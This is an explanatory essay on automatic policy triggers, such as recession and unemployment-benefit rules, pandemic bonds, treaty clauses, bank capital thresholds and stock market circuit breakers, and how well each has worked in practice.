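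No recession followed in 2024. The rule relies on a historical pattern that unemployment usually keeps rising once it has risen by half a point, but no theory implies that it must. Unemployment normally rises because people lose their jobs, but it also rises when more people start looking for work. About a third of the increase over the previous year came from people entering or re-entering the labour force, and Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm herself pointed to immigration. The other two-thirds came from people losing jobs, so the labour market had weakened. But layoffs were still below their pre-pandemic level, employers were adding jobs, and the economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter.

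Fortune (2025) gives part of the credit to the Federal Reserve's interest rate cuts, which began that September. If that is right, the alarm was not entirely false, because when an alarm leads someone to prevent the danger, the outcome looks the same as if the alarm had been wrong.

Congress had not attached any payments to the rule, so the government spent nothing when it triggered. Under the plan proposed in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (Sahm, 2019), the government would have sent households 0.7% of GDP, or roughly $200 billion in 2024, while the central bank was still trying to bring down inflation. The rule almost triggered again in November 2025, when the reading was 0.43, but the reading was down to zero by September 2026.

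### Benefits that stopped too soon

The United States already has one unemployment programme with explicit triggers. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under a 1970 law, Extended Benefits add 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment in a state is high. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) sets out the conditions:

| Indicator | Threshold | Extra weeks | Which states |
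| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of insured workers claiming ordinary benefits | 5%, and at least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | 13 | All |
| The same share | 6% | 13 | Those that choose it |
| Unemployment rate | 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 13 | Those that choose it |
| Unemployment rate | 8%, with the same comparison | 20 | Those that choose it |

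When a state no longer meets any of the conditions that apply to it, the extra weeks stop for everyone. These triggers have failed in three ways.

Unemployment triggers often fire late. In the recession that began in December 2007, the national unemployment rate took ten months to reach 6.5%. Triggers that require unemployment to be higher than in earlier years also end benefits if it stays high for long enough, even though jobs are still scarce.

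The third failure is that, since 1980, the first indicator in the table has left out anyone already receiving extended benefits. When people use up their 26 weeks of regular benefits and move to an extension, the indicator falls even though none of them has found work.

*Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, by Bell, Hedin and colleagues, describes how extended unemployment benefits ended too early in Minnesota. The benefits switched on in May 2020 and off in December, when the official indicator, which excludes people on extensions, fell to 4.80%, just below the threshold. With those people included, it would have been 7.41% and rising. In the final week, 25,302 people in Minnesota were receiving the benefits. The programme shut down in this way in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been relying on it, although some could move to an emergency programme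 that Congress had created.

Congress has passed emergency extensions of unemployment benefits in every recession for 40 years. In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber compared its decisions from 2001 to 2015 with simulations of 18 automatic designs. For the same total cost, Congress extended benefits when jobs were scarcer than the automatic designs did. Adding a Sahm rule to the designs made their targeting worse, because the rule can trigger while unemployment is still very low. State-level versions of the rule gave many false alarms, partly because early estimates of state unemployment are unreliable.

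But workers could not count on Congress to keep emergency unemployment benefits in place. The benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension dropped from 67 weeks to zero. The better argument for a trigger is that people can plan around it, even if legislators would have chosen slightly better dates.

Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*, are more favourable to automatic rules. They simulated the last two American recessions, replacing the stimulus laws Congress passed with an additional stabilizer tied to unemployment. In their main estimate, unemployment falls faster after 2009 because the support lasts longer, and inflation rises much less after 2020 because the support is smaller. The inflation result depends on how far the economy could have expanded production in 2021, which economists still dispute.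 The stabilizer would have reacted more slowly than Congress did in March 2020, when businesses were visibly closing but the official figures did not yet show it.

### Why Europe has no shared unemployment fund

Euro countries cannot cut their own interest rates or devalue in a recession, and EU rules limit their deficits. A shared fund could help the countries where unemployment rises most. European officials first discussed the idea in the 1970s. Fischer, Strauss and Spasova (2026) prefer *reinsurance* in *A European unemployment, reinsurance scheme revisited*. The fund would support national benefit systems without paying the unemployed directly. Members would pay in regularly, and a country would receive money automatically when its unemployment rate rose by one percentage point.

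Opponents mainly object that such a fund would create a "transfer union", in which some countries always pay for others. They also worry that insurance would give a government less reason to fix its labour market (moral hazard). The EU treaties restrict what the common budget can finance, and changing them requires every member's agreement. Germany's coalition agreement rules out a European unemployment scheme.

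Simulations that Fischer and colleagues cite suggest the first fear is exaggerated. Between 2000 and 2021, no country would have been a permanent payer or a permanent recipient, and the fund would have absorbed an average of 18% of income losses in deep recessions. But governments are deciding about the next twenty years, and the countries that will need the money seem easy to guess, unlike the targets of Goldschmidt's proposed nuclear resolution. Governments that expect to pay have little reason to give up their vote.

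In 2020 the EU did agree on a similar scheme, SURE, which lent money to 19 member states, mostly to subsidize the wages of people on shortened hours. It had no trigger and needed unanimity, but the Council adopted it on 19 May, less than seven weeks after the Commission proposed it. Fischer and colleagues think members accepted it so readily because the money was a loan. The Commission has proposed another crisis lending scheme for 2028 to 2034, but activating it would require a Council decision and the European Parliament's consent.

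### The pandemic bonds

Donors were slow to raise money for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, and the World Bank afterwards set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. In July 2017 it sold bonds and similar contracts to investors, who earned a high return but would lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met certain conditions. The Bank would then give that money to the world's poorest countries. The facility covered six groups of viruses for up to $425 million, but it could pay out only $195.84 million for a coronavirus.

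According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- There had been at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- The number of cases in those borrowing countries was growing exponentially.

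Artemis, a trade publication, reported that COVID-19 had far exceeded the thresholds for cases and deaths by the time it met the 12-week condition on 23 March 2020. The growth condition took longer because the certifying firm needed two weeks of data to calculate it. The firm announced on 17 April that the outbreak had met every condition, 108 days after China reported the first cases to the World Health Organization (WHO).

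The Bank argues that the money was early for the poorest countries, which had only 4,653 reported cases at that point, 0.62% of the world total. This is partly fair, but those countries were doing very little testing. Stopping an epidemic also costs least early on, and the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, objected in *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) that the facility released money only after an outbreak had caused a certain number of cases and deaths.

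The bonds' failure to pay out for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 is harder to defend. The outbreak killed more than 2,000 people, but almost all of them died in Congo, and the conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The drafters had insured against a pandemic that crossed borders, so the successful effort to contain Ebola within Congo also prevented a payout.

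Some of this complexity arose because investors wanted conditions that nobody could manipulate, and looser ones would have raised the price of the cover. The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors paid in premiums. But the bonds were due to expire on 15 July 2020, and if the pandemic had started a few months later, the poorest countries would have received nothing from them. The Bank did not renew the cover.

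### Cash before the flood

*Anticipatory action* releases humanitarian money before a disaster, based on a forecast. The United Nations tried it in Bangladesh in 2020, for floods on the Jamuna river. Under a two-step trigger, agencies would prepare when a river model gave a more than 50% chance of a flood of the size expected once in five years. They would act when Bangladesh's flood centre forecast, up to five days ahead, that the river would rise at least 85 centimetres above the official danger level. The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The UN's emergency fund had already committed $5.2 million, and the agencies had agreed in advance how to spend it.

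The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to the mobile phones of 23,434 households. The economists Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill, Stefan Dercon and Ben Brunckhorst compared recipients with similar households that had not been paid. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on expensive terms. Getting the money even a day earlier seemed to help.

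The payments were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. And because the comparison group received nothing, most of the results show that cash helps in a flood, not that early cash helps more than late cash. The World Food Programme and the World Bank tested the effect of timing more directly in Nepal in 2022, by randomly choosing which communities received cash before a flood and which received it afterwards. The early group ate and coped better at first, but the difference largely faded once the others had been paid. Early payment therefore seems to spare people some weeks of hardship without leaving them permanently better off. It is worthwhile if the forecast is good and paying early costs no more than paying later.

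### Indicator, money and delivery

The Bangladesh scheme had a simple indicator, money already set aside and a prepared way to deliver it. The indicator may matter least for speed. The World Bank's pandemic facility also had a *cash window*, which did not depend on the bonds' conditions. The facility's steering body, in which only Australia, Germany and Japan had votes, decided when the window paid. It gave $11.4 million for one Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018 and $50 million in 2019 for the outbreak that never triggered the bonds. The money reached WHO and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, within days of approval, faster than under the bonds' automatic trigger.

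The Council supported SURE, but no money had been set aside for it. Every member state had to sign a guarantee before the EU could issue bonds, and the first were not issued until October 2020, five months after the Council had agreed.

The pandemic bonds had the money but no prepared way to deliver it. Strohecker (2020) reported in *Coronavirus spread triggers World Bank pandemic bond payout* that when the bonds triggered, it was unclear when the funds would reach anyone. The steering body took ten days to divide the money among 64 countries, and the last of it had arrived by 30 September, more than five months after the trigger fired. Simpler trigger conditions could have started that process earlier but would not have shortened it. Minnesota, by contrast, had the money and was already making weekly payments to the people who needed it, so a better indicator would have been enough.

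## Which treaties change their own terms when a condition is met?

Some treaties and laws contain clauses that raise a limit or impose a duty when a stated condition is met, whereas disaster schemes release money without changing anyone's obligations. Governments have written such clauses for battleships, oil, fish, carbon permits and natural gas. Most of the clauses that worked as written required little of the governments that agreed to them.

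### Bigger guns if Japan stayed out

The United States, Britain and France signed a naval treaty in London in March 1936. Japan had walked out of the conference, and Italy did not sign either. Norman H. Davis, who had led the American delegation, called these omissions "regrettable but unavoidable" (Davis 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). The three signatories wanted to limit their battleships without ending up weaker than a country that had accepted no limits.

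Article 4 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. Nobody had to certify that the condition had been met, because everyone could see that Japan had not agreed.

The change came too late for Britain, which had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them to avoid delay. The United States, which had waited, switched its next class to 16-inch guns.

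The 35,000-ton limit on ship size did not rise automatically, contrary to a common assumption noted by the naval history site Navy General Board. Under Article 25, if an outsider built a ship above the limits, a member that felt threatened had to notify the others, consult them and wait three months. Such a breach was much harder to observe because Japan kept its plans secret. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was exceeding the limits, and it declined to say. They gave notice on 31 March and agreed on 30 June to a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons, so neither the raised gun limit nor the raised tonnage limit would have allowed an equal ship.

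### An oil trigger that members go around

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after an Arab embargo had caught them unprepared. Their *Agreement on an International Energy Program* contains a strong reversed default. If the members together lose oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their normal consumption, or can reasonably expect to, each must cut consumption by 7% and they must share the remaining oil. If the loss reaches 12%, each must cut consumption by 10%. Under a separate trigger, a single country that loses more than 7% absorbs the first 7% and the others make up the rest.

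Suppose the group has two members, North and South, which each use 100 barrels of oil a day. North imports half of its oil and South imports all of its own. A war then cuts South's supply by 20 barrels a day, which is 10% of the group's consumption. Both countries must cut their use to 93 barrels, or 186 in total, but only 180 are available. They take the other 6 from emergency stocks in proportion to their normal imports, so North draws 2 and South draws 4. North is therefore entitled to 91 barrels of current supply and South to 89. North still has 100, so it must hand over 9 barrels a day, although the war did not reduce its own supply.

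The IEA's Secretariat, made up of civil servants, decides whether the loss has reached the threshold. Governments then have up to eight days to review the finding, and must carry out the measures within another 15 days unless the Governing Board, the IEA's council, votes to stop them. Each country has three general votes, plus others based on its oil consumption. Under the 2022 voting table, which covers 30 countries, stopping the group trigger requires 23 countries with at least 60% of all votes. Any eight countries can therefore keep the measures in force, and so can the United States, Japan, Germany and France together. Stopping help for a single country requires the votes of 27 countries.

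According to the IEA's official history, the founders wanted officials to trigger the response because disagreement among governments had prevented a joint one in 1973. But the reversed default applies only if the Secretariat makes a finding. Otherwise, a country that wants help has to win an ordinary vote.

Sweden formally asked for the IEA's oil-sharing system to be activated in May 1979, when the Iranian Revolution had disrupted supplies and its own shortage exceeded 7%. The Board found too little support for activation and sent the case back to the Secretariat, which attributed the shortage to a severe winter, price controls and technical problems, including some with Soviet deliveries. Sweden's supplies recovered before any member had to share oil. The official history, which runs to the mid-1990s, records no other formal request. In 1980 the IEA's director narrowed the trigger without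 changing the 7% threshold, writing to governments that strikes, ordinary operating difficulties and normal market fluctuations were not meant to activate the system.

The 1979 crisis also showed that the threshold could miss serious harm. The members together were short by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5% of their consumption, yet oil prices doubled within the year. In 1981 and 1984 they agreed on a looser system for disruptions of any size. Under it, the Board must meet promptly and consider measures such as releasing emergency stocks, but nothing happens until governments decide.

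Members have several reasons to prefer releasing stocks. It puts more oil on the market, whereas the sharing system orders some countries to give up oil and all of them to use less. The American audit office, GAO, warned in 1981 that the United States would have to divert imports to other members in most disruptions. Governments also doubted each other. During the Gulf crisis of 1990, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* called the 7% threshold arbitrary and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk at sharing. As oil trading became more global, countries that were short could more easily buy oil, at a price. Paterson and Fleming (2021), in *The International Energy Agency*, wrote that no disruption had yet reached 7%, so until then members could leave the sharing system unused without breaking the agreement.

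That changed in 2026, when the war that began on 28 February reduced exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level, according to the IEA (2026). Oil & Gas Journal's *Middle East war triggers the largest supply disruption in history* (2026) reported that Gulf producers cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day. This is about a tenth of world consumption. When detailed data are missing, the IEA follows its manual and assumes that members lose the same share of their supply as the world does, so the loss was probably above the threshold.

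The members nevertheless used the looser system. They met on 10 March and agreed unanimously the next day to release 400 million barrels, the largest release in the IEA's history. The IEA's announcement did not mention the sharing trigger. Its *Oil security and emergency response* explains that the Secretariat now assesses each disruption case by case and expects consultations to take a couple of days. In 2026 the looser system was faster than the automatic procedure, which allows eight days just to confirm a finding.

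Delivery was slower, because each government released its oil on a timetable that suited it. The IEA reported that members eventually pledged 426 million barrels, including 172.2 million from the United States. By 15 October they had released about 330 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That averages 1.5 million barrels a day since the March decision, compared with an initial loss of at least 10 million a day. Abnett and Hansen (2026) reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that, with diesel at record prices in many markets, members agreed in October to speed up the release and put diesel first. The sharing system would have required every member to cut its consumption by at least 7%, which would have done more to close the gap but might have meant rationing.

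### A formula for bluefin tuna

A *harvest control rule* is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of how many fish there are into a catch limit. Before governments had one for Atlantic bluefin tuna, they bargained over the limit and often ignored their scientists' advice. In 2008 the scientists advised catching no more than 15,000 tonnes a year in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose members include the fishing countries, set the limit at 22,000 tonnes.

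ICCAT adopted a rule for setting bluefin catch limits in November 2022, after years of testing candidate formulas on simulated fish populations. Every three years, scientists combine surveys and catch rates into an index of abundance for each side of the Atlantic. The catch limit is a fixed proportion of the index, except when the index is low, when the limit falls more steeply. It can rise by no more than 20% at a time.

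The eastern limit for 2023 to 2025 was 40,570 tonnes a year. In a simplified version of the calculation, an index 10% higher would raise the limit to 44,627 tonnes. An index 30% higher would raise it to 52,741, but the cap would restrict it to 48,684. In 2025 the actual formula gave 48,403 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028, an increase of 19%, and ICCAT adopted that figure. The western limit rose by about 13%.

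ICCAT's members negotiate each country's share of the catch separately from the formula, and without agreed shares a catch limit may have no effect. In 2016, governments that fish in the Indian Ocean adopted a rule for skipjack tuna, which produced a limit of about 470,000 tonnes for 2018. They had not divided the limit among themselves, and their fleets caught roughly 30% more than it allowed.

### A reserve for carbon permits

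Power plants and factories in the EU need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they buy many of these permits at government auctions. After the 2008 recession, companies accumulated a large surplus of permits, which kept the price low. Since 2019, a *market stability reserve* has adjusted the supply without a vote. Each year the European Commission calculates the surplus from its registry of permits. The reserve withholds permits from the auctions if the surplus is above 833 million, and releases 100 million if it is below 400 million.

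At the end of 2023 the surplus was about 1,112 million permits. The rate was 24%, so the reserve withheld 267 million permits over the following auction year. By 2025 it had not released any.

Under the original formula, at the 24% rate, the reserve withheld 200 million permits if the surplus was 834 million but none if it was 832 million, so a tiny change in the count could move the price. Since a 2023 reform, the reserve withholds only the excess over 833 million when the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million. At 1,096 million, that excess is 263 million, which is also 24% of the surplus, so there is no jump when the 24% rate takes over.

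EU legislators have rewritten the rule twice since creating it in 2015. In 2018, before the reserve started, they raised the withholding rate from 12% to 24% for its first five years and decided that the reserve would later cancel permits it no longer needed. In 2023, the reserve cancelled about 2.5 billion permits, and legislators extended the higher rate to 2030. Poland, which burns a lot of coal, asked the EU's court to annul the reserve and lost in 2018.

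### A gas price cap that never fired

European gas prices reached about €340 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, after Russia cut deliveries. In December, EU ministers agreed on a cap that would take effect if the price of gas for next-month delivery at the main Dutch trading hub met two conditions for three working days. It had to exceed €180 and be at least €35 above a reference price for liquefied gas on world markets.

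The second condition reflected Europe's competition with Asia for tankers. If gas was expensive everywhere, a European cap would only send the tankers elsewhere. Suppose the Dutch price was €220 and the world price €170. The €50 gap would have activated the cap, and traders could have bid no more than €205, which is the world price plus €35. If the world price was €200, the gap would have been €20 and the cap would not have been activated. The cap would have lasted at least 20 working days unless suspended, either automatically in a gas emergency or by the Commission if supplies were at risk.

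ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, calculated the reference price every day. By the time the cap took effect in February 2023, the Dutch price was only about €50. The cap was never used and expired on 31 January 2025.

ACER and ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, looked for effects of the cap in March 2023 and found no significant ones they could attribute to it. They could have missed an effect, because a mild winter, lower demand and new gas imports were all pushing prices down, and there was no comparable market without a cap. ESMA also warned that if prices approached the threshold, traders might move to private deals or to exchanges outside the EU. The exchange operator ICE had already opened a parallel market in London as a precaution. The cap ended 13 months before shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Qatar's gas tankers use, collapsed in 2026.

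### Who measures, who pays and who rewrites the rule

| Clause | Who computes the indicator | Who loses most if it fires | Later changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval gun limit | Nobody needs to | A navy that has already ordered smaller guns | None, but members negotiated a higher limit on ship size in 1938 |
| Oil sharing | IEA Secretariat, partly by estimate | Members that still have oil | 7% unchanged, with looser procedures added in 1981 and 1984 |
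| Bluefin catch limit | Scientists | Fleets, if the limit falls | Formula unchanged through the 2025 decision |
| Carbon reserve | European Commission | Companies that need permits, especially those burning coal | 2018 and 2023 |
| Gas price cap | ACER | Gas buyers, if tankers go elsewhere | Extended by a year, then expired |

Governments use the tuna rule and avoid the oil trigger, even though a neutral body computes the indicator for both. Who loses explains more of this difference than the quality of measurement does. When the oil trigger is met, particular countries have to give up oil for the benefit of others, and governments can work out beforehand which countries those are likely to be. Frequent renegotiation doesn't mean a clause has failed. The carbon reserve is the clause that legislators have changed most often, and it has also taken effect most often. Nobody has needed to correct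 the 7% oil threshold because members bypass it.

These cases mostly support the view that a rule may run smoothly only because it requires little of the parties. The naval clause allowed governments to do what they already wanted. The bluefin rule has not yet cut a catch limit, and the gas cap never constrained anyone. Fleets ignored the skipjack rule when it required restraint, and the Board hesitated when Sweden invoked the oil trigger.

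But rules that demand little can still be useful. Without the naval clause, the three signatories might not have accepted any limit on guns while Japan remained free to build. The bluefin rule also restrains governments in good years, when they might otherwise raise the catch by more than the stock can sustain.

The carbon reserve is the strongest counterexample, since it withholds hundreds of millions of permits a year. But governments give up less than it seems, because they sell fewer permits at a higher price. Companies and their customers bear most of the cost. Poland objected, but EU states had adopted the reserve by qualified majority, and Poland could not ignore the rule without facing the EU's court. The IEA has no such court and no formal sanctions for a member that refuses to share its oil.

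## What do bank and stock market triggers show about late and false alarms?

Members of the International Energy Agency have never shared oil under their 7% trigger, so nobody knows how often it would have been right. There is much more evidence from finance. Between January 2006 and September 2010, the American trigger for weak banks fired for 569 banks, mostly too late to save them. The numerical trigger for wiping out Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds also failed, since the bank was still far from the threshold when Swiss officials wiped them out in 2023. China's 2016 rule for pausing stock trading probably made traders sell faster.

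### Five categories of bank

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owns and repaid everything it owes. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After hundreds of American savings banks collapsed in the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for seeing trouble and doing too little about it. In 1991 Congress took away some of their discretion. Under a procedure called *prompt corrective action*, regulators must place every bank in one of five categories and restrict it more as its capital falls. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the American audit office, gives the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis:

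| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of all assets | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8 | Below 4 | Below 4 | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
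| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 | Below 3 | Below 3 | Regulators can have managers dismissed |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | 2 or less (on a stricter definition of capital) | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Risk-weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. A bank must pass all three tests to be adequately capitalized, so a bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% is undercapitalized. Regulators may also move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, after offering it a hearing. The law therefore combines an automatic trigger with an advance authorization.

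### How late the capital ratio falls

Suppose a bank has made $100 million of loans, using $95 million from depositors and $5 million from its owners. Its capital is 5% of its assets. Some borrowers stop paying, and the bank will eventually lose $4 million. Until it records that loss, the ratio stays at 5%. Once it does, $1 million of capital remains against $96 million of assets, or about 1%, and the bank drops directly from the top category on this measure to the bottom one.

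During the financial crisis, 569 banks fell below the capital thresholds. Of these, 270 failed, nearly half of them after two quarters or less in the lower capital categories. Another 223 were still in trouble in September 2010, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble. The trigger gave so few false alarms that the thresholds were probably too low. Another 25 banks, about one in twelve of those that failed, did so without first falling below the thresholds. Regulators told GAO that early in the crisis banks often ran out of cash before their capital fell far enough.

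Congress wanted the procedure to protect the insurance fund, but all 270 banks that failed after triggering it cost the fund money. Their median loss to the fund was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that failed without triggering it. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the procedure reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

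This comparison leaves out banks that never came near the thresholds because they feared them. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, said banks often hold extra capital for this reason. They also said the 90-day deadline gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which raises their bids. State regulators under pressure to spare a local bank could cite the law as a reason to close it. These benefits are plausible, but GAO's loss figures don't measure the deterrent effect.

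Better warnings of bank failure were available. In early 2007, bad loans made up 1.29% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.64% at comparable healthy banks. A year later the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%, though most of the failures did not come until 2009 and 2010. Supervisors had 82.5% of the 252 failed banks that GAO checked on a watch list within two years of their failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators often took no enforcement action in that time, or acted only in the last days.

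GAO wanted Congress or the regulators to add other triggers, such as one for bad loans. Its statistical model, which combined several indicators, estimated an average failure risk over the next year of about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the procedure, compared with 3% for healthy banks. By the earlier formula, intervening at 20% is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than four times as much damage as a needless intervention. That seems likely for a mild measure, such as a limit on growth, but not for closing the bank. The model benefited somewhat from hindsight, although researchers had identified most of its indicators in the 1990s.

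GAO had already identified this weakness in a 1991 study of troubled banks, describing capital as "a lagging, rather than a leading, indicator". GAO's *Bank Supervision* proposed a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress required regulators to act on low capital but let them decide whether to act on most other signs of trouble.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest American bank, failed on 10 March 2023 without setting off the capital trigger. GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures* (2025) notes that its capital measures were strong in 2022. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 it had unrecorded losses of about $15 billion on bonds that it planned to keep until they matured, compared with capital of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave these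 losses out of its capital ratio. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Supervisors had known about many of the bank's problems, and GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) traces their concerns back to 2018. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) reports that the bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, six times the median rate at its peers. In May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco gave the bank seven more months to correct a serious fault in its cash management. Supervisors downgraded the bank in June and began work on an enforcement agreement in August, but had not finished it when the bank failed. Signature Bank failed two days later. The FDIC had cut its overall rating from 2 to 5, the worst score,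 only the day before it closed.

A better indicator would have helped only if someone had also been required to act on it. After GAO's 2011 advice, the regulators considered triggers based on measures other than capital, but raised the capital thresholds instead. GAO has since asked Congress to require noncapital triggers.

The same agencies moved quickly once the banks had collapsed. The law requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, unless its board, the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury Secretary agree that this would endanger the financial system. All three agreed, and on Sunday 12 March the agencies guaranteed every deposit at both banks. By the FDIC's first estimate, protecting the uninsured deposits accounted for $19.2 billion of the $22.5 billion cost. The guarantee may well have prevented further runs, but it also gave large depositors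 elsewhere a reason to expect the same treatment, much as the homeowners on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain expect protection. Federal Reserve staff raised this concern at the time.

### Credit Suisse's bonds

Banks can also sell high-interest bonds with a contract that lets the bank cancel the debt if its capital falls below a stated share of its risk-weighted assets, usually 5.125% or 7%. Some versions convert the bonds into shares instead. In the earlier example, suppose $3 million of the bank's $95 million had come from such bonds. After the $4 million loss, cancelling them would raise its capital from $1 million to $4 million, or about 4% of its assets, without the bank having to find new investors during a panic.

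Credit Suisse had reported a ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, at least twice the level that would trigger the cancellation of its bonds. But it was losing deposits fast, and on 19 March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over. That day the government also added an article to an emergency ordinance, and the financial regulator, FINMA, used it to order Credit Suisse to cancel all these bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares.

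The contracts had a second condition, a "viability event", which could include government support that improved the bank's capital. The government and the central bank had given plenty of support. About 3,000 bondholders went to court. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), the judges found in October 2025 that the support had only supplied cash and that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so no viability event had occurred. They also found that the order had no adequate legal basis and that the new article was unconstitutional. They revoked the order but have not decided whether the bondholders get their bonds back.

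FINMA (2025) said it would appeal and described the write-off as part of a package to stabilize the bank that needed extraordinary state support. The Federal Administrative Court's *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025) put the other bond cases on hold until the Federal Supreme Court rules.

That ruling was still pending in late October 2026, but the Supreme Court had sided with the government in related cases. It upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue when it dismissed a claim for damages (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). In October it held that the finance ministry had lawfully cut the bonuses of the bank's top three levels of managers (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). It also criticized the lower court in that case for reading the law too narrowly (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht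 stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). This may help FINMA, though the bondholders can also rely on a contract whose conditions, in the lower court's view, were not met.

Bondholders have done worse in the United States. In July 2026 a New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over claims of about $370 million because Switzerland has sovereign immunity, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026). The ruling does not bear on whether the order was lawful.

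FINMA had a reasonable case for acting before the ratio fell to 7%. Credit Suisse was short of cash, which a capital ratio doesn't measure, and the bank could have collapsed before the ratio fell that far. But investors had bought the bonds understanding that they would lose them only under stated conditions. If officials can order the same loss when those conditions haven't been met, investors can no longer learn much about their risk from the threshold. The Swiss could have avoided part of this dispute by writing a clear power to act in a cash crisis into both the law and the contracts beforehand.

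### When traders see the halt coming

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too far in a day. American regulators introduced these halts, called *circuit breakers*, after the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% on 19 October 1987. They hoped a pause would let traders gather information instead of selling in a panic. Under the current rule, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

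China introduced a tighter version on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, explains the *magnet effect*, in which an approaching trading halt can lead traders to sell sooner. Suppose the market is down 4.5% and trading halts at 5%. A trader who could sell at any time might wait for more news. With a halt so close, she risks being stuck with her shares while the news gets worse, so she sells now and accepts a slightly lower price. Her sale brings the market closer to the halt, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to sell.

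The four economists built a model of a market and ran it with and without a circuit breaker. The circuit breaker generally lowered prices. As the market approached the threshold, prices swung more widely and large falls became more likely than large rises, so the probability of a halt grew faster and faster. Investors wanted a discount on shares they might be unable to sell for a while, and the discount grew as the halt drew nearer.

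They then looked at trades from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index. Because halts are rare, they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As that distance shrank, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and trading volume rose. This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations. A market close to a halt has usually just had terrible news, which would also make prices swing, and no one can observe how the same day would have gone without the rule.

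### Four halts in March 2020

The American breaker had fired only once, in October 1997, before the pandemic set it off four times in ten days in March 2020. The market did not reach the 13% level on any of those four days, whereas in China the second limit followed the first both times. The American levels are six percentage points apart, while the Chinese ones were two points apart. China's market also normally swings more, so a 5% fall was less unusual there.

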